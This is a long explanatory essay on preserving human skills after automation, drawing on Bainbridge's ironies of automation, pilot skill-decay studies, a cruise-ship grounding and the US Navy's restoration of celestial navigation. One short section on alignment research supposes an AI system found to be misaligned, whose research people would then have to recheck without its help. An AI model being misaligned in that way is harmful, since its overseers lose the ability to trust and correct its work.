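# Keeping human skills alive after automation: lessons from navigation, aviation and nuclear power for AI alignment research

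## Why keep a skill that a machine has made redundant?

A fallback skill is one that people keep so that they can do a task if the automation fails or they stop trusting it. One example is celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the measured heights of the sun, moon, planets or stars. At the US Navy's Surface Warfare Schools Command in Newport, Rhode Island, junior officers stand on a roof and measure the height of the noon sun with a sextant, a hand-held instrument that measures the angle between the horizon and a body in the sky. GPS can fix a position to within yards, while even a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles out, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. Yet the Navy has resumed teaching celestial navigation after having stopped, and the commander of its surface forces has ordered ships to practise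 it on open-ocean crossings, as the U.S. Department of War reports in *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*.

NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* gives two reasons for the Navy's return to celestial navigation. The first is that an enemy could jam the satellite signal, hack it or shoot the satellites down. The second is that the admiral in charge of Navy training wanted officers to understand the fundamentals. He compared an officer without them to a driver who blindly follows the car's navigation system to the wrong place. People therefore need to be able to work without the machine when it fails and to judge it while it is still running, and a program that teaches one ability may not teach the other.

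### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill from lack of use. It matters most when people train for something they may not do for years. *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007) gives the examples of military reservists and of disaster teams, who may go years without evacuating anyone and must then do it well without retraining.

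Deskilling is a decline in skill across a whole workforce because machines do the work. Skill decay among experts contributes to it, but a workforce can lose a skill even if nobody forgets anything. Experienced people retire, and their replacements never learn the skill because they have only worked with the machine.

Medical writers call the newcomers' problem "never-skilling". Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, follows a *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues in using the term for students who pass through training without learning to reason for themselves, because AI did the reasoning, and in keeping "deskilling" for experienced clinicians. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol presented these two risks together with a third, "mis-skilling", which is the learning of bad habits from an AI system's errors. Quinn concedes that the case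 for never-skilling is so far mostly theoretical. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A refresher course assumes that the person once had the skill, so a newcomer needs the original training instead, including practice at work that the machine would do faster. Newcomers' lack of skill is also easy to miss, since a student can look fluent as long as AI is available.

### Bainbridge's argument

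Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explained why automation tends to undermine the people it leaves in reserve. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers see human operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of harder tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

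The operator now has to watch the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong. Stepping in takes control skill, the practised hand-and-eye part of a task, to steady the process, and cognitive skill to work out what has failed. Operators develop both skills by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

Operators who stop practising manual control lose their fine timing first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the results, because a strange response could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

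Cognitive skill poses two difficulties. First, people recall knowledge readily only if they use it often, and they build this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching does little on its own. Second, a good decision depends on a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture. Someone called in suddenly won't have it, regardless of their skill or earlier practice.

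People take over from the machine when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary operation required, but they now have less than they used to.

Having the operator only monitor the system does not solve the problem. Experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task" because the plant's owners installed it to make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

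She thought the automated plants of her day might depend on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, practice on a simulator.

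Bainbridge cited experiments to support her argument, but she did not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. She reported the worry about later generations only as "some concern". She also did not think practice was always the answer. She argued that a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so cheaply and simply, and that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

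*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a reason why a sensible organisation might let a skill go without anyone being complacent. In its economic model, an organisation uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much practice to pay for. The reviewers catch some errors even while the checker works, but the better the checker, the fewer extra errors additional skill catches, until practice is no longer worth its cost. In the paper's simulation, an organisation with a weak checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors in normal running and 75.0 per cent at the moment the checker fails. An organisation with a strong checker catches 99.3 per cent in normal running, drops routine practice entirely, and catches 21.5 per cent when the checker fails. The gap shrinks to six points after ten periods because retraining starts at once.

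These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. The model also provides the best case against preserving skills. Averaged over normal periods and failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors (8.8 per cent against 15.0) and has lower costs. An organisation that cares only about its average may be right to let the skill lapse. The case for keeping it applies when performance during a failure must not fall below some minimum and nobody can pause the work, bring in outside experts or fall back on a second machine.

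Where those conditions hold, it is too late to start retraining people after the failure. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a hypothetical team that loses a tenth of its capability each period. New training takes four periods to have any effect, so to stay above the minimum throughout, the team must start about 37 per cent above it.

### What the skill is for

A preserved skill can serve three purposes. It can let people take over after an obvious failure, such as a blank screen. It can help them notice when a machine that seems to be working is wrong. It can also help them judge when to take over, which requires weighing uncertain evidence because the machine may be right and stepping in has its own drawbacks.

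The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows that the ability to take over is of little use without the other two. In June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) traced the accident to a GPS antenna cable that came loose within an hour of departure. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, an estimate from course and speed alone, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. The only audible alarm lasted one second, in a room behind the bridge console. More than a day later the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

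The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the same GPS unit, much as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs, so they failed to notice the error. The second officer, who was on the last watch, also showed poor judgement. He did not see a buoy that he expected, but told the captain that he had seen it. Lookouts then reported a flashing red light and blue and white water ahead, and he did nothing. Taking over would not have needed a rare skill. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, he would have found Nantucket on the radar by changing its range from 6 miles to 12.

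People can also make the opposite mistake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

A program can succeed at one of these purposes and do little for another. In 2022 the crew of the assault ship USS *Essex* crossed from Hawaii to the San Diego area by sextant and paper chart, covering over 1,800 nautical miles in six days. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* puts their average distance from the planned track at two nautical miles. That is strong evidence that this crew could take over from GPS. But they knew from the start that they had no GPS, because their navigator had planned it that way, so they got no practice at noticing a receiver that gives wrong positions without warning. Sextant skill might help with that too, if officers routinely compare sextant and GPS positions.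 A sight accurate to a few miles would expose a GPS error of 17 miles but not one of half a mile, which is enough to put a ship on a shoal.

### Four tests for a program

The following questions help to tell a program that preserves a skill from one that exists mainly on paper.

- Is the practice compulsory? Practice takes time, and the machine does the job anyway, so voluntary practice tends to lose out to other work.
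- Does anyone measure the skill? Attendance records show that people turned up. Gan and Gan propose testing people without the machine, on new cases with planted errors, and counting false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.
- Does the practice resemble the real failure? The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had learned the bridge system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it in routine conditions, which probably taught him very little about malfunctions. There is a limit to what any program can do here. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for the unexpected has to teach general strategies.
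- Does the program train new people? If it only refreshes the skills of those who once did the work by hand, it ends when they retire.

Gan and Gan discuss two very different American examples. A nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to find out how often they did. The reactor rules are better at compelling practice and measuring skill, though an annual test shows only how operators cope with the faults that its designers thought to include.

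### The case of alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, for example by designing training methods and testing models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. AI systems now do part of this work, which puts researchers in a position like that of Bainbridge's operators. They often defer to an AI system, relying on its research or judgement without being able to check all of it. People might have to resume the work because a model becomes unavailable, or because they find evidence that it is misaligned. In the second case, they would need to re-examine the research the model had already produced, without its help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and warns that their users may never build the expertise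 needed to step in. In alignment research, those users would include the next generation of researchers.

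## Which skills fade when automation takes over, and how fast?

Bainbridge gave no figures for the loss of control skill and cognitive skill, but experiments supply some. In one kind, researchers teach people a task, keep them away from it for weeks or months, and then test them again. In another, they test working professionals whose equipment does part of the job. The second kind is closer to automation, because an airline pilot using an autopilot is still working, but it rarely gives a rate of loss. Both kinds suggest that cognitive skill fades sooner than control skill. Control skill also fades, mostly by becoming less precise, and it seems to last well only in people who learned it thoroughly to begin with.

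### Forgetting in general

Researchers who pool many studies in a meta-analysis express skill loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Someone who was average at the end of training and then lost one standard deviation would fall to about the 16th percentile of the original group.

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay in 1998, using 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) summarises their results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People lost almost nothing within a day of training and about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. They lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). The figure for more than a year comes from only three data points, and about half of the data came from gaps of a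 week or less.

The newest meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. On average, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. But the analysis includes only tasks with a physical component, so it cannot show whether cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) compared the two, using 111 effects from research on workplace training. Loss was greatest on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and few physical ones, and least on strongly physical tasks that needed little thought.

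These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. In Tatel's version of the newer analysis, the length of time without practice explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between studies in accuracy loss. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that definitive answers about how much skill people keep without practice "remain elusive", partly because of weak study designs.

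The averages may also understate how much skill people lose, because people relearn a skill while researchers are testing it. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt of a test by two feet and leaves the other nine within six inches of the hole. The average looks good despite the first putt, but someone who takes over from a failed machine may get only one attempt.

More initial training is one of several things that help people keep a skill they aren't using. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, reviewed the research for NASA, which was planning space missions too long for astronauts to rely on training before launch. People who had trained more lost about as much skill as people who had trained less, but they performed better after the gap because they had started from a higher level.

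Occasional use also helps. Tatel found that the monthly loss of accuracy was 0.06 standard deviations smaller in studies where people had some chance to perform the task during the gap. That difference is most of the average monthly loss. There was no clear benefit for speed. Because this comparison is between studies, other differences between them may explain part of the effect.

Practice does not always need expensive equipment. Gardlin and Sitterley describe experiments in which soldiers learned a 92-step procedure for a missile system. Those who trained on an artist's reproduction of the equipment did as well as those who trained on the equipment itself, at the end of training and four weeks later.

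Relearning a skill is usually much faster than learning it. In the studies that Gardlin and Sitterley reviewed, people typically regained their old level in less than half the original number of trials, and sometimes recovered three-quarters of the loss within five minutes. Procedures took much longer to relearn than tracking tasks, in which a person keeps a pointer or a vehicle on target. A pilot whose manual flying has declined may therefore recover it during the flight, but may not relearn a forgotten procedure in time.

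### Four months without flying

In a classic experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Trainees who had learned control skills thoroughly, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, kept them surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. These cognitive skills included recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014).

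American rules reflect the same contrast. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions clear enough to navigate by sight, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding.

The trainees left both sets of skills unused for the same four months, so a difference in practice cannot explain why one set faded more. But Gardlin and Sitterley doubted that tracking tasks and procedures are distinct kinds of task. Tracking tasks have a natural pattern in space and time, whereas early experimenters often made people memorise arbitrary sequences of switches. Perhaps people remember well-organised tasks better. If so, mental skills need not fade quickly just because they are mental, which matters when applying these results outside the cockpit.

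### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues studied what happens to pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. Their 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for American carriers and averaged 17,844 flight hours. Each pilot spent about five hours in or around a full-scope simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center.

To test control skill, the researchers compared three levels of automation on a route already stored in the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along it. At the highest level, the autopilot flew. At the middle level, the pilots moved the controls themselves, guided by a display called a flight director that shows which way to steer, while an automatic throttle managed the engines. At the lowest level, they flew on "raw data", working out their control movements from the basic instruments.

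The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the course needle to the end of its scale. Adding up their counts for course, speed and altitude gives the following totals.

| Phase of flight | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
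| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | Not tested | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Casner and colleagues concluded that control skill was largely intact. That seems fair for the arrival and approach, but the missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, is an exception. In the paper's table, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when flying on raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director. The paper's text reports the higher rate with the flight director, so either the text or the table contains an error. The researchers' explanation, that this busy phase overwhelmed the pilots' instrument scanning, fits the table better.

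The researchers found no link between how much the pilots said they practised and how well they flew. This is only weak evidence that practice makes no difference, because too few pilots practised fully by hand for a useful comparison. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew without the autopilot, but only two at least sometimes turned off the flight director as well.

#### Navigation

The researchers then took away the flight management computer. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons, following a paper chart and resetting the equipment at each stage. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none had practised it recently.

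Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error. Almost all could still work the equipment (15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it), but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and so passed two miles or more to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Three others announced that point at least three miles too early or too late.
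- Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

The figure of one in 16 exaggerates the contrast with control skill, because each pilot had ten chances to make an error. The pilots made 27 navigation errors in 160 opportunities, or 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all the hand-flying on raw data. But the navigation errors were more serious. Pilots who missed an assigned altitude while navigating missed it by 4,686 feet on average, compared with 732 feet for those who strayed while flying the arrival on raw data.

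Most of the pilots sometimes steered by hand, but none navigated by beacon, so part of the gap may reflect practice rather than the type of skill. Mengelkoch's experiment is better evidence that the type matters, because its participants went without practicing either skill.

#### Instrument failures

Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that would normally warn the crew and introduced three faults. In the first two, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude and the pilot's heading indicator pointed the wrong way, but other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong.

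| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. They were less reliable at checking it, and all five who did not compare altimeters left their assigned altitude. Even pilots who diagnosed a problem did not always respond well. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until it triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, and the others received between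 4 and 13.

Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other pilots, perhaps because such training repeats a few familiar failures.

#### Wandering minds

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time under the autopilot, 12 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7 per cent when they flew by hand on raw data.

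Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also got more stall warnings during the airspeed failure, with a correlation of 0.76. Mind wandering was not significantly related to errors in course, speed or altitude when pilots flew by hand. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their cognitive skills by following closely what the automation does, and that those who let their attention drift lose them.

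The result is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it. Some pilots may be less attentive in general, which would make them both daydream and miss items on a chart, with no loss of skill over the years. The study also had only 16 pilots, so the true correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 for navigation and from 0.4 to 0.9 for stall warnings. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study which found that pilots' minds wandered in uneventful periods, when the designers of the automation had expected them to plan ahead. The companion study used the same simulator sessions, so it is not independent support.

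The experiment probably made the pilots look worse than a real crew would, because the copilot was working for the researchers and did not point out mistakes, and most of the pilots had never flown to the airport.

The experiment also cannot show how fast cognitive skill fades, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, wrongly credits them with finding a decline of about 30 per cent over four months, and uses the figure to work out how often pilots should train.

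### Evidence that control skill fades too

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reached a less reassuring conclusion about control skill. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand on raw data, following radio beams down to the runway. The four groups were short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they get fewer chances to handle the aircraft.

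The long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams, and a pilot's fleet predicted performance better than any other factor. Recent practice in manual flying mattered more than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

Much of the apparent conflict with Casner's experiment comes from what each team measured. Casner's team counted only large errors, so a pilot who strayed by eight knots and 200 feet would have had a perfect score. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed on average, which picks up much smaller differences. Long-haul pilots can therefore fly less precisely than short-haul pilots and still make few errors that would matter in operation. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) studied how airline pilots' handling related to their recent flying, and their results fall between the other two. Casner and colleagues say they found a similar "rustiness" with few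 significant errors.

The teams disagree about whether recent practice protects control skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann have the stronger evidence because they tested nearly eight times as many pilots, chose them at random and compared groups whose practice clearly differed. But airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random, so the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly.

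Gillen (2010) is harder to reconcile with the idea that control skill stays largely intact. He tested 30 airline pilots, whose average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the standard of 4. A stricter standard than Casner's would explain some of the difference. But most of Gillen's pilots said they regularly flew by hand, so either that practice was not enough or they practiced less than they thought.

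None of these teams had tested the same pilots before the pilots came to rely on automation, so the results show how well groups of pilots flew when tested, and only indirectly how much skill each pilot had lost.

### Pilots who had only just learned

Casner's volunteers had spent 73 per cent of their flight time in aircraft with a flight management computer. They still had extensive experience without one, roughly 4,800 hours per pilot.

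New pilots lose much more. *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) followed Federal Aviation Administration employees who had recently qualified as private pilots. A check pilot flew with them and scored 29 tasks, from take-off to emergency landings, as he had done when they qualified. The study began with 42 pilots, and 21 remained for the last check.

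Seven pilots had no further training, and the share of scored items on which they made errors rose by 26.6 percentage points in the first eight months, when most of their loss occurred. Another group took about 40 hours of instrument training over the same period, and their error rate rose by only 5.8 points. It rose by another 21.5 points over the next eight months, when they had little further instrument training. Childs and colleagues concluded that extra training delays the loss of skill but does not prevent it.

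These pilots got worse at nearly every task, including those that mainly required handling. They tended to decline most on tasks that combined control and cognitive skill. At the final check, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, and 70 per cent began at least one of the stall exercises incorrectly.

Pilots in the airline studies may therefore have kept their control skills because they had spent years flying by hand, which fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines and flight schools emphasize basic handling less in initial training. None of these experiments tested newcomers who had learned mostly with automation.

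### Confidence and performance

Pilots could make up for some of this loss if they knew which skills had faded and practised those. Childs and colleagues tested whether pilots know this by asking them to predict how well they would perform each task in the eight-month check, then to rate themselves afterwards, before the check pilot gave them any feedback. The pilots had a moderately accurate idea of their overall standard, but their ability to predict or judge their performance on individual tasks was negligible, even just after the flight.

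Pilots may therefore know they are out of practice without knowing what to work on. Gillen's study suggests a similar problem among professionals, because its pilots reported regular hand-flying but scored below the standard. However, reporting how much one practises is different from predicting how well one will perform.

The private pilots' written exam scores fell over the first eight months, but a pilot's score was unrelated to the number of errors he or she made in the air. A written exam therefore would not have shown whose flying skills had faded. Childs and colleagues recommended periodic checks for private pilots who fly infrequently, to identify the specific tasks that need work.

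## How did the US Navy lose celestial navigation and bring it back?

The pilots in these experiments had all learned the skills they later lost. The US Navy, by contrast, largely stopped teaching celestial navigation to new officers for about a decade. When it decided to resume, it had to find people who could still teach the subject.

### How a sextant gives a position

A navigator can find a ship's position from the stars because, at any moment, each star is directly overhead at only one place on Earth. Kruse, in *Celestial Navigation*, calls that place the star's ground position. Someone standing there sees the star 90° above the horizon. As they move away, the star sinks by one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) for each nautical mile, so the navigator can calculate the distance to the ground position from the star's angle above the horizon.

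In practice, navigators compare the height they measure with the height they expected:

1. The navigator estimates where the ship is from its last known position, course and speed. This is the assumed position.
2. She measures the star's height with the sextant and notes the time to the second. Suppose the height is 42°30′, after small corrections for the height of the deck and the bending of light by the air.
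3. She looks up the star's ground position at that second in an almanac.
4. She calculates how high the star would stand if the ship were exactly at the assumed position. Suppose the answer is 42°22′.
5. The measured height is 8 minutes greater, so the ship is 8 nautical miles nearer the ground position than she assumed.

The formula for step 4 is sin(height) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle). The declination is the latitude of the ground position, and the hour angle is the difference in longitude between the ground position and the ship.

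A navigator needs two stars to find the ship's position. If a star's height is 42°30′, it is 47°30′ short of overhead, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 2,850 nautical miles around the star's ground position. The circle is so large that the part near the ship is almost straight, and the navigator draws it on the chart as a line at right angles to the star's bearing. A second star gives a second line, and the ship is where the two lines cross.

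An accurate clock matters as much as an accurate angle. The Earth turns 15° an hour, or one minute of arc every four seconds, so a four-second clock error shifts the ship's calculated longitude by one minute of arc. That is one nautical mile at the equator and about 0.84 nautical miles at the latitude of San Diego. Errors in the angle have a similar effect, since one minute of arc equals about one nautical mile, according to the engineering laboratory Draper (2018). In Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), a Naval Academy instructor put a skilled navigator's accuracy at about 1.5 miles.

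Navigators also need to see the horizon and the stars at the same time, which limits star sights to dawn and dusk. They can use the sun during the day, but at night they mostly have to wait for dawn.

Measuring the angle from a moving deck is a control skill, while choosing the stars, doing the calculation and keeping a running estimate of the ship's position are cognitive skills, which tend to fade sooner.

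### How the Navy stopped teaching it

The Navy stopped checking sailors' celestial navigation before it stopped teaching it. In the mid-1990s it dropped the subject from ship inspections and from the exams for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation, according to a master chief interviewed for Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. Later that decade, a review board recommended that the Naval Academy drop it too, because it "is seldom used in the fleet", the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator reported.

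Sources disagree on whether the Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in 1998 or in 2006. It probably did so in two stages. In 1998 it cut the required course and added lessons on computer navigation. Newspapers reported that students would no longer have to master the sextant. Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars* called that report misleading, because the Academy planned to keep teaching the sextant and was replacing the pencil-and-paper calculation with a commercial computer program. A newsletter from the navigation school Starpath also reported that the Academy would keep sextant practice on its summer cruises.

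The Academy removed what was left of its celestial navigation teaching in 2006, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), its announcement of the subject's return. The Navy ended celestial training in the fleet the same year. Its officer training program at civilian universities had stopped teaching the subject in 2000, and its Officer Candidate School did not teach it either. By 2010 the Academy's curriculum manual did not mention it.

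The Navy had sensible reasons for dropping celestial navigation. GPS was far more accurate, and the government had never shut it off. Young officers also had to learn the Voyage Management System, the electronic charting system that Navy ships now use, and the admiral in charge of training told NPR that "we don't have infinite training time available". *The Future of Celestial Navigation and the Ocean-Going Military Navigator* (Garvin, 2010) reports that the Academy's superintendent in 1998 said he had never used celestial navigation in the fleet. This roughly matches the prediction of Gan and Gan's model that practice stops being worth the effort as the machine improves.

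The loss mainly affected newer sailors. On the assault ship USS *Bonhomme Richard*, only one quartermaster had learned celestial navigation in a standard classroom. He had joined the Navy in 1990, when early GPS equipment gave a position every eight to ten hours and sailors used the stars in between. The skill survived on that ship because he stayed in the Navy for more than 25 years and taught the others himself.

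Volunteers had tried to keep the skill alive more widely. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to stay in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case the country needed to train many navigators in an emergency. At its peak, the foundation had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002 because, as Carraway told Military Times, "The old celestial navigators all passed away."

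### Why officials changed course

In 2011 the Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to navigators and assistant navigators on surface warships. In 2015 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, ordered it restored to the training of new officers.

Officials worried most about attacks on GPS, NPR reported. The deputy head of the Academy's navigation department said "there's no backup." Arneson adds that cyberattacks were not the most likely cause of failure, since an electrical fault or a broken satellite could also leave a ship without GPS.

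Accidents strengthened the case for teaching the basics. In 2013 the minesweeper USS *Guardian* ran aground on a reef in the Philippines that its digital chart showed in the wrong place. According to the Navy's report, as quoted by HeraldNet, the crew had relied "exclusively on electronic fixes derived from GPS" and had not heeded lighthouses. A 2017 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute also cites the cruiser USS *Port Royal*, which ran aground in 2009 after several equipment failures. Investigators concluded that the crew still had enough working sensors and visual cues to prevent the grounding.

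These accidents are good evidence that crews trusted their screens too much, but weaker evidence that they needed sextants. The *Guardian*'s chart showed the reef in the wrong place, so even a perfect star sight would have agreed with GPS and not revealed the error. Checking the ship's position against the lighthouses would have been more useful. The main argument for celestial navigation is that a ship might lose GPS in the open ocean, where there are no landmarks.

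The Academy began by adding only three hours of celestial navigation, taught with slides, homework and tests, to an existing course. Midshipmen learned the theory, but "they do not learn to use the sextant", a spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator. Officers training as navigators at the Navy's school in Newport had 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. Nearly 600 midshipmen also got some exposure to celestial navigation at sea, on summer cruises.

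An Academy instructor said at the time that "we're just baby-stepping it". Three hours of instruction could not produce people able to take over from GPS, though it may have been a reasonable start. Training for quartermasters and for junior officers across the surface fleet followed in 2017.

### Cadets who had never stopped

The U.S. Merchant Marine Academy in Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy to help it rebuild its course.

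In 2016 the captain of the destroyer USS *Benfold*, Commander Justin Harts, admitted that he was "pretty rusty" at celestial navigation and not up to teaching it. Four Kings Point cadets were due to join the ship, so he challenged them to work with his quartermasters and navigate from Yokosuka in Japan to Guam without GPS or the ship's inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from measurements of the ship's own motion.

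On the first night, the cadets used Mars and several stars to fix the ship's position to within five nautical miles of the GPS reading. By the end of the voyage, they and the quartermasters were holding daily accuracy contests. With only a watch and a pocket calculator as modern aids, the ship covered 1,341 miles and stayed within four miles of its track, close enough to sight Guam.

Kings Point kept teaching celestial navigation largely because its graduates need licences. American law requires officers on ocean routes to have classroom training in the subject, and the international convention on seafarers' training requires them to be able to fix a ship's position by the stars. Because its students must pass an outside exam, Kings Point can't drop the subject when its own staff decide it is out of date, as a naval academy can. Even so, in 2002 the U.S. Coast Guard, which sets the exam,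 lowered the pass mark for celestial navigation from 90 to 80 per cent.

Holding a licence also does little to make people practise. Deck officers on the US Army's ocean-going vessels train to the same celestial navigation requirements as civilian deck officers. Garvin surveyed 90 of these Army officers in 2010, and 78 replied. A third agreed that they used celestial navigation only in school or to prepare for it. Forty-two per cent said that, as masters of a vessel, they required their watch officers to use it at sea. One instructor told Garvin that if the master does not require practice, the watch officers "simply will not do it".

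### The voyage of the USS *Essex*

The *Essex* exercise of February 2022 was the idea of the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Caroline Stanton. She planned it with Walter O'Donnell, the lead navigation instructor at Newport, who joined the ship for the crossing. They later described it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025), an article in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* that Stanton wrote under the name Chlaupek.

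The rules were stricter than on the *Benfold*. The navigators could not use GPS, the electronic charts, or STELLA, the Navy's computer program for celestial calculations. They also did not use GPS readings of the ship's speed and course. They worked out every position by hand and plotted it on paper.

#### Preparation

Stanton had been teaching the crew since she came aboard in April 2021. Before the deployment, she ran a course for junior officers and quartermasters that began with theory and ended with sextant practice on deck. The crew then kept celestial plots on two ocean crossings, from San Diego to Guam and from Japan to Hawaii, while all the electronics were still working. They compared their results with GPS to see how far off they were each time.

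That feedback may have been the most valuable part of the training. People who practise without it can repeat the same mistake for months.

#### Safeguards

The bridge screens went dark a few miles off Oahu, but a separate team in the combat information center still tracked the ship on GPS. Its members had orders to say nothing unless the ship strayed 10 nautical miles from its planned track. Even then, Stanton said, her own team could not have used GPS to get back.

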